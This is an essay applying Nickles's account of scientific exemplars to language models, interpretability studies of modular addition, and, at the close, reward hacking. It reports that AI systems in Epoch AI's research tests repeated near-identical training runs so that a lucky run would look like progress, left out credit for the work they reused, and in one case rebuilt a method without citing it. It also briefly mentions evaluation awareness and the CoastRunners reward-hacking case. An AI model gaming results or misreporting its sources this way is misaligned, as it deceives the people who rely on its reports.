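Planck's law is evidence against fixed exemplars. If exemplars were fixed, Kuhn could also say little about where a fundamental new one comes from, except that somebody has a sudden insight and it spreads. Nickles concluded that exemplars rarely, if ever, stay fixed throughout a period of normal science. He prefers an evolutionary account, in which scientists vary their exemplars, the community selects among the variants, and revolutions build up from many modifications.

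Kuhn could reply to the dilemma that some parts of an exemplar can change while others stay fixed. The formula and the problem it solved stayed the same from 1900 to 1924, so physicists could use them to judge each new version of the derivation and its interpretation. But Kuhn would then have to concede that physicists replaced the way of setting up the problem, which is the main thing he thought students get from an exemplar.

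Kuhn may do better to accept the blurred line, keeping his claim that science undergoes large changes but giving up the idea that they come as sudden breaks. Physics didn't become quantum physics on a particular day, but the physics of 1926 was very different from that of 1900. Nickles observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) that people still dispute whether any revolution has been Kuhnian in the strict sense. Historians who look closely at the supposed revolutionaries of early modern science find that they all remained partly within the old traditions.

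### Fruitful or just wrong?

If scientists may reinterpret their exemplars, they need some way to tell a good reinterpretation from a mistake. The history of Planck's law suggests that this involves two questions. Historians can settle whether Einstein understood Planck correctly, using only Planck's writings, but physicists have to judge whether Einstein's version was worth pursuing. The answers can differ, since on Kuhn's account Einstein was wrong about Planck and right about radiation.

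From the start, physicists had one good test of a new interpretation, which was whether it still gave the formula that measurements had confirmed. Ehrenfest and Kamerlingh Onnes used this test in 1914, and the independent light quanta of 1905 failed it. The theory Kuhn attributed to Planck had a similar weakness, since continuous energies in ranges as wide as hν violate the conditions of Boltzmann's theory when hν is large compared with kT. Van Dongen notes that Einstein was the first to point this out, in 1910.

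Several interpretations can give the same formula, so physicists also looked at what else an interpretation could explain. Einstein applied quantised energies to the heat capacity of solids in 1907, and Bohr applied them to the atom in 1913. These successes persuaded physicists that the energy of matter is discrete. Most still rejected light quanta until Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments in 1922 and 1923.

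In the meantime they had to decide whom to take seriously. Nickles says Planck had trouble recognising what Einstein and Ehrenfest had made of his work, but tried to understand them because their other achievements had shown they were serious scientists. That is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but it favours people who already have a reputation.

Physicists eventually accepted the light quantum partly for the wrong reasons. After Compton, they still treated it as an independent particle, so the objection of 1914 still applied, and Bose had not yet published his answer to it.

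## Language models: learning from solved problems without a case library

Experiments on people have not settled whether an expert still needs to remember the problems she trained on. In his 2002 chapter, Nickles asked whether textbook exemplars could drop out of memory once they had trained "the neural net that we call the central nervous system". A neural network, natural or artificial, consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Training changes these strengths so that the network can respond to something new without looking up past examples. If experts work like this, a physicist could forget the pendulum problem and still notice when another problem resembles it.

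The question came partly from a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. They asked two people to imagine kitchens, offices and other rooms, and to say which of forty features each room had. Each feature became a unit in a small network, and two units were strongly connected if their features tended to occur together. When they switched on the unit for an oven, the network settled into a state in which the units for a refrigerator and a sink were on too. The network behaved as if it had a schema for kitchens, although no part of it described a kitchen.

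Nickles called both this idea and the group's suggestion that people solve even logical problems mainly by turning them into problems they are already good at broadly Kuhnian. But a network that fills in the contents of a kitchen is far less capable than one that can set up an equation for a pendulum. Language models can set up such equations, so they are a much better test of his question.

### Three ways to use a solved problem

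A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. When a worked physics problem appears in its training data, the network predicts each piece in turn, and the training program slightly adjusts billions of connections to make the correct piece more likely. The network doesn't store the problem as a separate record, so it has no case library that a program could search one item at a time. It may still be able to reproduce a text that appeared often in its training data, and in some sense it can therefore retain cases.

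People can also put solved problems into the prompt, the text that a model receives along with a question. These examples leave the connections unchanged and affect only the answer at hand. Suppose a prompt contains two solved problems with an invented symbol, and then a new one:

2 ◇ 3 = 10

4 ◇ 1 = 20

3 ◇ 5 = ?

The answer could be 15, because both solved answers are five times the first number. It could also be 24, because adding the two numbers and multiplying the sum by the first also gives 10 and 20. If the prompt includes the working, "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 2 = 10" and "4 + 1 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20", 24 is clearly the better answer, because the working mostly settles how the new problem is supposed to resemble the old ones.

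In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured the effect of including the working in a prompt's examples. The company's PaLM model solved 18 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when its eight examples gave only the answers, and 57 per cent when they included the working. But examples don't always teach a method. In the same year, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in prompts for classification tasks with random ones, and performance fell only a little. The models could apparently do these tasks already, and the examples mainly showed them which task to do and what form the answer should take.

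The third way is retrieval, in which a program searches an outside store for text that resembles the question and adds it to the prompt. Many programs turn the question and each text into lists of numbers and pick the texts whose numbers are nearest to the question's, much as Kuhn's planned program would have compared birds. The model processes the retrieved text like any other part of the prompt.

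### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Prompts and retrieved texts are easy to inspect, but it is harder to find out which training documents a model draws on. Researchers could in principle remove a document, train the model again and see what changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too long, so Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical approximation in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It estimates how much more or less likely a model's answer would be if a given document had counted slightly more in training.

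They applied it to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion adjustable connections, and to a sample of 5 million short training documents. Half of the 80 questions for each model asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the other half needed simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents outside the top 500. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. For every slope question,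 the larger model's top 100 included documents that showed how to calculate a slope.

The models therefore didn't seem to be looking up old answers. But the finding doesn't show that they relied on exemplars rather than rules, because "procedural knowledge" covers both. One influential document was a short program that finds the equation of a line through any two points, which is a general rule. Many others contained similar arithmetic with different numbers, and so were more like exemplars. The study also sampled only part of the training data, so the most influential documents could have been outside the sample, though Ruis and colleagues give good reasons for doubting this.

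Methods of this kind can also match examples by layout rather than content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions from five tests in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false and multiple choice. They compared the changes that each set of examples would make to a model's connections. The changes had a similarity of about 0.4 when the sets came from different tests but shared a type of format, and about zero when the sets contained the same questions in different types of format. By this measure, a network in training groups problems by how they look on the page, rather as Chi's physics novices did.

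Kim and colleagues studied examples used to fine-tune an already trained model and used a simpler measure of influence, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one. Ruis and colleagues had also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence, though they concluded that formatting explained some of the pattern.

### Removing the worked examples

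Researchers can retrain small models with chosen examples removed. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a network of 152 million connections from scratch, half on web text and half on made-up arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply a number and then add to the result, but none that add first and then multiply. A third of the way through training, the network solved all 200 test problems of the second kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3.

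This is a small but clear analogical extension, and the network made it without a case library. The researchers then returned to a point in training where the network had just begun to solve the test problems and continued from there several times, each time leaving out one kind of material.

| Material left out | What it looked like | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | A mixture of everything | 148 |
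| Worked examples | Start, steps and results in a fixed layout | 0 |
| Single sums | 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Computer code | x = 17, then x = x × 2 | 139 |
| Sentences | "Start with 17. Multiply by 2 to get 34." | about 144 |

None of the material in this experiment stated a general rule, so the result does not show that exemplars work better than rules. The sentences and the code went through the same kind of calculation as the worked examples, in a different form. Lee and colleagues point out that only the worked examples shared the layout of the test. Without them, the network may have kept its ability to do arithmetic but lost the ability to use it in that layout. The experiment shows that the network needed solved problems in the right notation, which is a narrower point than Kuhn's.

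Lee and colleagues have another result that bears more directly on what Nickles asked. They ranked individual passages by their influence on a short stretch of training. When they repeated the training with a different random starting point or other settings, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one, though the same kinds of passage mattered. So the network needed worked examples but no particular one. In this respect its examples were more like the Latin verbs in Kuhn's comparison than like legal precedents.

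The data a network has learned from may also not be the data it should train on next, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues. Nickles similarly suspects that experts at the frontier use different exemplars from the ones they were trained on.

### Unfamiliar problems

Keith Holyoak, who had run the experiments on the general and the tumor, worked with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu in 2023 to test GPT-3 on analogies. The model did as well as university students or better on most of the tests. In one type of problem, it had to work out what *ijk* should become if *abc* becomes *abd*. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and several GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the models did much worse, which suggested that they depended on having seen the usual alphabet so often.

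Those models are now several generations old. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. A model that could only repeat familiar patterns would not score this high.

Current models are worse at working out from examples what someone wants, although that task sounds easier. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe testing models on the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the group's graphics and asked for a new one. It produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task produced a simple one. The model missed what mattered in the examples, which presumably showed restraint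 as well as colours and fonts. A player in a game can try an action to see whether it works, but a model has no comparable way to find out that its chart is too crowded.

### Giving the library back

Some developers have now added case libraries to language models. A 2025 review by Kostas Hatalis and colleagues argues that case-based reasoning could help with two weaknesses of AI agents, their tendency to make things up and their poor memory from one task to the next. (An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, over many steps.)

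Memento, which Huichi Zhou and colleagues described in the same year, is an agent of this kind for questions that require long searches. After a task, it stores the problem, its plan and whether the plan worked, and it retrieves similar cases when it plans the next task. The connections of the underlying model never change. The library raised its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on types of question for which it had collected no cases.

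Older case-based programs could retrieve a case but had trouble adapting it. In Memento, the language model adapts the case using abilities it acquired in training, and the library lets the system learn from experience after training ends. The gain from the library is useful but fairly modest, so most of the system's ability must come from the network. Still, a model that had already learned from an enormous number of solved problems did better when given a few relevant ones, as a human expert might.

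Memento also stores its failures. Nickles had complained that the exemplars in Kuhn's early work were nearly all achievements, although people also learn from mistakes. A standard textbook on case-based reasoning recommends storing both successes and failures.

### AI systems as researchers

If models learn so much from solved problems, one might expect them to be good at Kuhn's normal science. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to match a recent human discovery. Each system had a large amount of computing time to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. The standard was a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper describing that method or had access to the internet.

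Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, adjusted for the extra time its own method took, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would look like progress, and their write-ups barely mentioned the earlier work they had used.

Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when given the paper's text. Kuhn described a similar difficulty among physics students, who understood a textbook chapter but struggled to solve the problems at the end of it.

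Epoch AI next tested six models, including newer ones, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none met the group's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

On Nickles's account, human researchers reuse ideas all the time, so reuse is not a fault by itself. Settling for the first attempt is worse, because Maxwell's vortices and CHEF's stir-fry both needed revision before they worked. These systems often reused a solution without adapting it enough.

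AI systems nevertheless proved famous open conjectures in the same year. A research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in three days, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of that proof.

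These results show that systems trained on old solutions can produce more than routine work, but not that they can do so without building on earlier work. The physicists Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the Yang–Mills proof relied on earlier human work that had not received proper credit.

The difference between the proofs and the failed research projects probably has a lot to do with checking. A proof-checking program removes the worry in the *Meno* about failing to recognise the answer, because it accepts a complete formal proof and rejects a faulty one, however unfamiliar the argument is. The result of a training experiment is less certain, because a useless method can score well by luck. A research plan is even harder to check, and researchers have to judge it by what they have learned from earlier good work. Nickles observed that the Meno problem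 arises even in the search for purely deductive proofs. The AI systems had to work out where to look for a proof without help from the checker.

### What a network can show about a scientist

Language models can extend solved problems to new ones without a searchable library of cases or rules written by people, which partly answers Nickles's question. Human experts may therefore do the same. Anyone who thinks skilled problem-solving must depend on stored cases or explicit rules now has to explain why humans would need them when a language model doesn't.

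This doesn't show that human experts work the same way. A physics student becomes competent after perhaps a few thousand problems, with teachers and apparatus, while a language model reads more text than any person could in a lifetime. Much of that text came from people who had themselves learned from exemplars. Networks may also differ from brains in how they use what they have learned, even when both reach the same answer. The dispute about hidden rules also remains unresolved, because a trained network might contain something that works like a rule even though nobody put it there.

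Nickles has become more cautious about such comparisons. In his later writing on what he calls alien reasoning, he describes the intelligence of machine learning as somewhat foreign to human thinking, and as a challenge to experts' sense of which ideas are promising. But he thinks that much of our own thinking is alien to us too. Herbert Simon's early programs imitated what people said while they solved problems, which assumed that people have access to the sources of their thoughts. The experts who couldn't state their rules had already cast doubt on that assumption. On this view, a network's strangeness is a poor reason to say that it reasons unlike a scientist, since nobody clearly understands how scientists reason.

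Researchers can retrain a small network from scratch with every pendulum problem removed from its training data, which they can't do with a physicist. Lee and colleagues' method could test Kuhn's claim more directly if one network were trained on general laws without any solved problems and another on solved problems without the laws. Kuhn would expect the first to have trouble setting up a new problem. If it had no trouble, his account of physics students could still be right, but he could no longer say that a law is useless to any learner who hasn't seen it applied.

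## Modular addition: a solved interpretability problem extended to others

A trained network might contain something that works like a rule. To find out, some alignment researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, where they study a network's connections and internal activity to work out what procedure produces its answers. They hope eventually to check what an AI system is doing without having to trust its behaviour or its own explanations.

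The field's standard solved problem is how a small network does modular addition. Since 2023, researchers have applied the solution to other networks and tasks, disagreed about whether it fits them, and questioned the original solution. Nickles wrote about exemplars before any of this work, and the researchers don't present it in his terms, so the connection to his account is this report's own.

### Adding on a clock

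In modular arithmetic, numbers start again after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on the answers to 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

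The first clue came from Tom Lieberum, who noticed that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Neel Nanda worked out that the network was using these waves to treat each number as an angle, add the two angles and read the answer from the sum.

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for the first and −1 and 0 for the second. Two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

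cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2, which is 8 + 6 modulo 12. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

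A lead of 0.13 is rather small, so the network does the same sum on several circles and adds up the scores. Suppose each step on a second circle is 150° instead of 30°. On that circle, 1 and 3 score −0.87, which cancels their score on the first. The correct answer, 2, then has a total score of 2, and the next highest, 0 and 4, have 1 each. The network that added modulo 113 used five circles.

If this explanation is right, waves at five frequencies should account for nearly everything in the network's output, and they did account for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. The network got much worse when the team deleted any of the five, and somewhat better when they deleted everything else. The team also traced the waves back through training and found that they had been building up for thousands of passes before the test results suddenly improved. That improvement came while training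 was removing the memorised answers.

This gave other researchers a problem, a method and an idea of what a good answer looks like. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* shows how useful the last of these can be. That 2025 paper turned to modular addition to study recurrent networks, which process their input one piece at a time, because researchers already knew what a good solution should look like. It found the trigonometric method there too. Nickles thought exemplars help investigators recognise an answer in just this way. (The first solution also had ancestors, as his reply to the origins problem would predict. Nanda's team took its general approach from earlier studies of image and language models.)

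### A second method behind the same circles

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the trigonometric method the Clock and looked for it in two kinds of network trained to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer. In the other, they fixed attention, which normally varies how much weight each input gets, so that both numbers always counted equally. Both kinds of network arranged the numbers in circles, so anyone who knew the earlier result would have expected both to use the Clock.

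But the Clock has to multiply cosines and sines together, and a transformer can use its attention to do this. With attention fixed, the second network needed another way. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used the midpoint between the two numbers, and called this method the Pizza. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°. Every other pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. For example, 10 + 4 is 2 and 11 + 5 is 4, but both midpoints are exactly at the centre. (With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, and a network can use several circles to make up for the pairs that come close.)

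Because of this weakness, a Pizza network should score the right answer lower when the two inputs are far apart on the circle, while a Clock network shouldn't. The second network's scores did depend on this distance. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

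If nobody had thought of the Pizza, 75 per cent might have looked like fairly good support for the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested the Clock's formula on artificial scores that followed the Pizza formula exactly, and found that it explained 81 per cent of their variation. A good fit to a familiar solution is therefore weak evidence unless someone has also tried an alternative.

Both networks had circles, but on this account they used different procedures. Researchers who classified networks by their circles would have been a little like Chi's physics novices, who grouped together all the problems with inclined planes.

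### From numbers to shuffles

Meanwhile, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had extended the solution to a task that looks nothing like clock arithmetic in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). In their acknowledgements, they trace the project to a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw how representation theory, a branch of mathematics, could apply to it.

The task was to combine shuffles of five objects. There are 120 such shuffles, and doing one after another always has the same result as a single shuffle. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition, but the likeness is far from obvious. The order of two shuffles usually matters, for instance, while the order of two numbers in a sum never does.

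Representation theory assigns each member of a group a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for two members gives the matrix for the two combined. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations, and multiplying two of them produces the two trigonometric identities above. Nanda's method is then one instance of a general recipe in which the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by how nearly its inverse cancels the product.

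Chughtai and colleagues adjusted the exemplar as well as the new problem, as physicists did with Planck's law. The trigonometry that had looked like a trick for adding numbers in the first paper was, in the second, a special case of a method that could work for any finite group.

They tested the recipe on seven groups, and the evidence mostly followed the pattern of the first study. In their main network for five objects, two of the possible sets of matrices explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores, and deleting them ruined the network's performance. The multiplication was harder to find. In the largest cluster of neurons, the matrix of the combined shuffle explained only 11 per cent of the variation in activity, while the matrices of the two separate inputs explained 77 per cent. Deletions showed that the network depended on the 11 per cent, but not how the neurons had produced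 it.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They quickly noticed the same concentration on a few sets of matrices, then found that the raw activity of most single neurons took only a handful of distinct values.

In a typical neuron, one value depends on where the first shuffle puts a certain object, and another on a similar fact about the second. The two values cancel exactly when the combined shuffle puts a particular object in a particular place, so the neuron activates only if the object isn't there. Twenty-five such neurons, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles without multiplying matrices. A set of all the shuffles that put a given object in a given place is an example of a coset.

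Stander and colleagues showed how the earlier study could have found matrices even if the network was using cosets. Both teams had used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern up into waves, in a form adapted to groups. Viewed this way, activity based on cosets also looks concentrated on a few sets of matrices. They judged most of the earlier evidence compatible with either explanation. They couldn't reproduce the rest, including the matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. They also replaced the function that turns negative activity into zero with one that drops the minus sign. This improved the network, as their explanation implied but the earlier one didn't.

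The Fourier transform had been the right tool for addition, and it also revealed something real in the shuffling networks. But it emphasised what the two cases had in common, and the team that relied on it most missed a pattern visible in a simple plot of single neurons.

### Putting the explanations to a stricter test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had part of the answer. Their explanation is easiest to picture with four objects, each labelling one corner of a tetrahedron. Any reordering of the labels corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which a matrix can describe, so Chughtai and colleagues were right about the matrices. But anyone watching only one corner can't distinguish between movements that send it to the same place. Those movements form a coset, as Stander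 and colleagues had found. For five objects, the shape has five corners and needs four dimensions.

The new account also solved a puzzle from the first shuffling study, in which networks often learned one set of four-by-four matrices but much more rarely another set of the same size. Wu and colleagues calculated that the first set needs a shape with five corners, and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the second needs ten corners and at least 100 neurons.

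Earlier studies had tested explanations mainly by deleting or altering parts of a network. Wu and colleagues thought that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. They wrote a program that used their explanation to do this in 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair of shuffles. For 45 of the 100 networks they trained, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. For about half, it guaranteed nothing, and inspection showed that many of these did not match the explanation. The coset explanation alone guaranteed nothing for any of the 100. This is only weak evidence against it, because a good explanation can also yield no guarantee if researchers translate it badly into a proof.

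They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew couldn't fit the coset explanation, and the results went in the same direction. Passing the interventions was therefore weaker support for the explanation than it had seemed, though they could still have exposed a mistake. Stander and colleagues had criticized the evidence from the first shuffling study on similar grounds.

Planck's successors could check each interpretation against a formula that measurements had confirmed. But the networks in these studies solve their tasks almost perfectly, so nearly any serious explanation predicts the right answers. Researchers therefore have to choose between explanations using evidence from inside the network, where a familiar pattern can mislead them.

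### A return to the original problem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one abstract method. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number below 91. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because it is the only number below 91 in both the list 3, 10, 17 and so on and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on.

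A network could similarly use several groups of neurons to narrow down the answer. The lists have to be approximate for a prime modulus such as 59. This explanation is so abstract that it might fit almost any method that works by elimination, but it predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and in the experiments it did.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later challenged the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded one network of each type from those Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined groups of neurons together. In both networks, the signals reaching the neurons formed the same filled disc, which Zhong and colleagues had associated only with the Pizza. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly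 trained networks. The team concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues had defined it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

The same study found a third arrangement, shaped like a ring doughnut, in networks that keep the two inputs separate. Zhong's test sorts networks into Clocks and Pizzas by whether their scores depend on the distance between the inputs. The doughnut networks show almost no such dependence, so the test would probably misclassify them as Clocks. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* also receive the two inputs through separate connections, and they score very high on the Clock side of the test.

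The exemplar itself is in some doubt. The circles, the small number of frequencies and the way the network reads off its answer have held up well, but researchers still disagree about how the network gets from two separate angles to their sum. The argument over shuffles was also about this middle step, where Chughtai and colleagues had inferred a matrix multiplication. The Fourier transform made the beginning and end of the calculation easy to recognise, which may have tempted researchers to fill in the middle from the mathematics.

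The solution still guides useful searches. A 2024 study reported that networks that multiply modulo a prime used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the method to multiplication by using discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. They put the numbers in a new order, revealing a likeness to a clock that is hard to see in the usual order. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth number, which is 5.

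### Arithmetic in language models

All these networks were small and trained on a single task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) applies the Clock to three language models with six to eight billion parameters, which had learned to add from ordinary text. The sums were not modular, and both numbers were below 100.

They found that the models represent a number on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps and also along a straight line. A circle and a line together make a helix, like a coiled spring. In 68 + 57, the 10-step circle gives the last digit, 5, and the 100-step circle gives the last two digits, 25. The line can then distinguish 25 from 125.

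To test this, they gave a model the wrong first number, then replaced its internal record of that number with a reconstruction of the right one. A reconstruction from the helix raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the complete original record and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix. This is strong evidence that the helix matters for addition. The helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the same size on multiplying by 1.5, integer division and solving a simple equation, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

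The evidence for the Clock itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark treated the appearance of a helix for the sum as compelling support, but the Pizza also produces the angle of the sum, by a different method. They also acknowledged a rival view that language models add by combining many separate rules of thumb.

More recent work gives a reason to expect circles in some models but not others. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and a long number may span several. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch to add numbers spread over several tokens have to calculate sums modulo 1,000, which leads them to represent numbers on circles. When each number fits into one token, other strategies also work, and whether circles appear depends on the training method. This is a better guide to where the old solution applies than resemblance alone, because it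 identifies the feature of the task that makes that solution relevant.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using addition in base 10. The modular addition exemplar could still mislead a researcher studying how Llama handles months. Months are a natural subject for modular arithmetic, so a researcher who remembered the exemplar would probably look for a clock-like circle of twelve.

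### Does interpretability have exemplars?

Modular addition has some marks of an exemplar in Kuhn's narrow sense. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls it a "canonical problem". Researchers also use parts of the solution as routine checks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which is about generalising between languages, tested its networks by keeping only five wave components and then removing those five, much as Nanda's team had.

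But a Kuhnian exemplar is a solution that a community accepts, and interpretability researchers still disagree about what this solution is. That disagreement is more basic than the kind Kuhn allowed for, which was about what makes a solution good. The researchers mostly share a way of working, in which they train a small network on a task they understand completely, look for periodic patterns, and delete components. Rouse reads Kuhn as treating a paradigm mainly as a set of skills, and on that reading a shared way of working might be enough to count as one.

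Nickles also expected the exemplars of a mature field to cover its main types of problem, and modular addition falls far short of that range. Nanda and colleagues warned in 2023 that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress during training were specific to one small task. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still named grokking as the setting where researchers had demonstrated such measures most completely.

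Interpretability researchers have also argued about Kuhn. Chris Olah and his co-authors called the field pre-paradigmatic in 2020. The post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* later supported a similar view with a thought experiment from neuroscience. Someone who studied a microprocessor by disabling its parts, as interpretability researchers do with networks, would learn little about how it is organised, even though researchers understand microprocessors completely.

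Sharkey (2025) disagreed in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He argued that the field already has a paradigm and has gone through two waves within it, that the second wave had recently entered a crisis, and that a third might be about to begin. In reply, Adam Shai regretted that the field had inherited this paradigm, given how hard it has been to do computational science on brains.

Part of the disagreement is about what "paradigm" means. Sharkey defines it as "a distinct set of concepts or thought patterns", including theories, which is close to Kuhn's wide sense. A field can have a paradigm in this sense and still lack solved problems that everybody trusts. Interpretability seems to be in roughly this position, though modular addition is a partial exemplar for people who study small networks.

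A commenter on Sharkey's post asked what difference the answer should make to anyone's work. On Nickles's account, it should make some difference, because scientists who trust their exemplars can reasonably choose problems that resemble ones already solved. The history of modular addition suggests that interpretability researchers can use such resemblances to decide where to look, but shouldn't yet count them as evidence of what they have found.

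Nanda has since changed his research goals. In the modular addition work, success meant explaining a whole network, but an exemplar can mislead a field by setting a goal that doesn't carry over to larger problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explains why his team now prefers tasks that it can test on current models and that bear on urgent safety problems. One influence was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested.

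In Nickles's terms, this change of direction is a heuristic appraisal. It doesn't imply that the explanations Nanda and others had already found were wrong.

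## Reward hacking: from a list of failures to a problem that can be studied

The researchers who studied modular addition started from a success and tried to repeat it elsewhere, but other alignment researchers start from a failure. Kuhn's early work offers them little help because, as Nickles complained, nearly all its exemplars are achievements. Nickles points out that this makes Kuhn the opposite of Popper, who held that scientists learn from their mistakes, and he thinks both accounts are incomplete.

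Kuhn did allow for correction, as in his example of Johnny at the zoo, who calls a goose a swan until his father corrects him. Kuhn later wrote about "contrast sets", groups of concepts such as swan, goose and duck that define one another partly by their differences. But these sets distinguish kinds of things rather than successes from failures, and Nickles also had in mind cases that people remember because they ended badly. Janet Kolodner recommends storing such cases in her 1993 textbook on case-based reasoning, and Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote several books about design failures, wanted engineering students to learn from a library of them.

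The Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the wind's steady sideways push, but not for how it could make a light, slender deck twist. Engineers now test models of such decks in wind tunnels.

### A boat that didn't finish the race

Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on its measured objective without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a famous case, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

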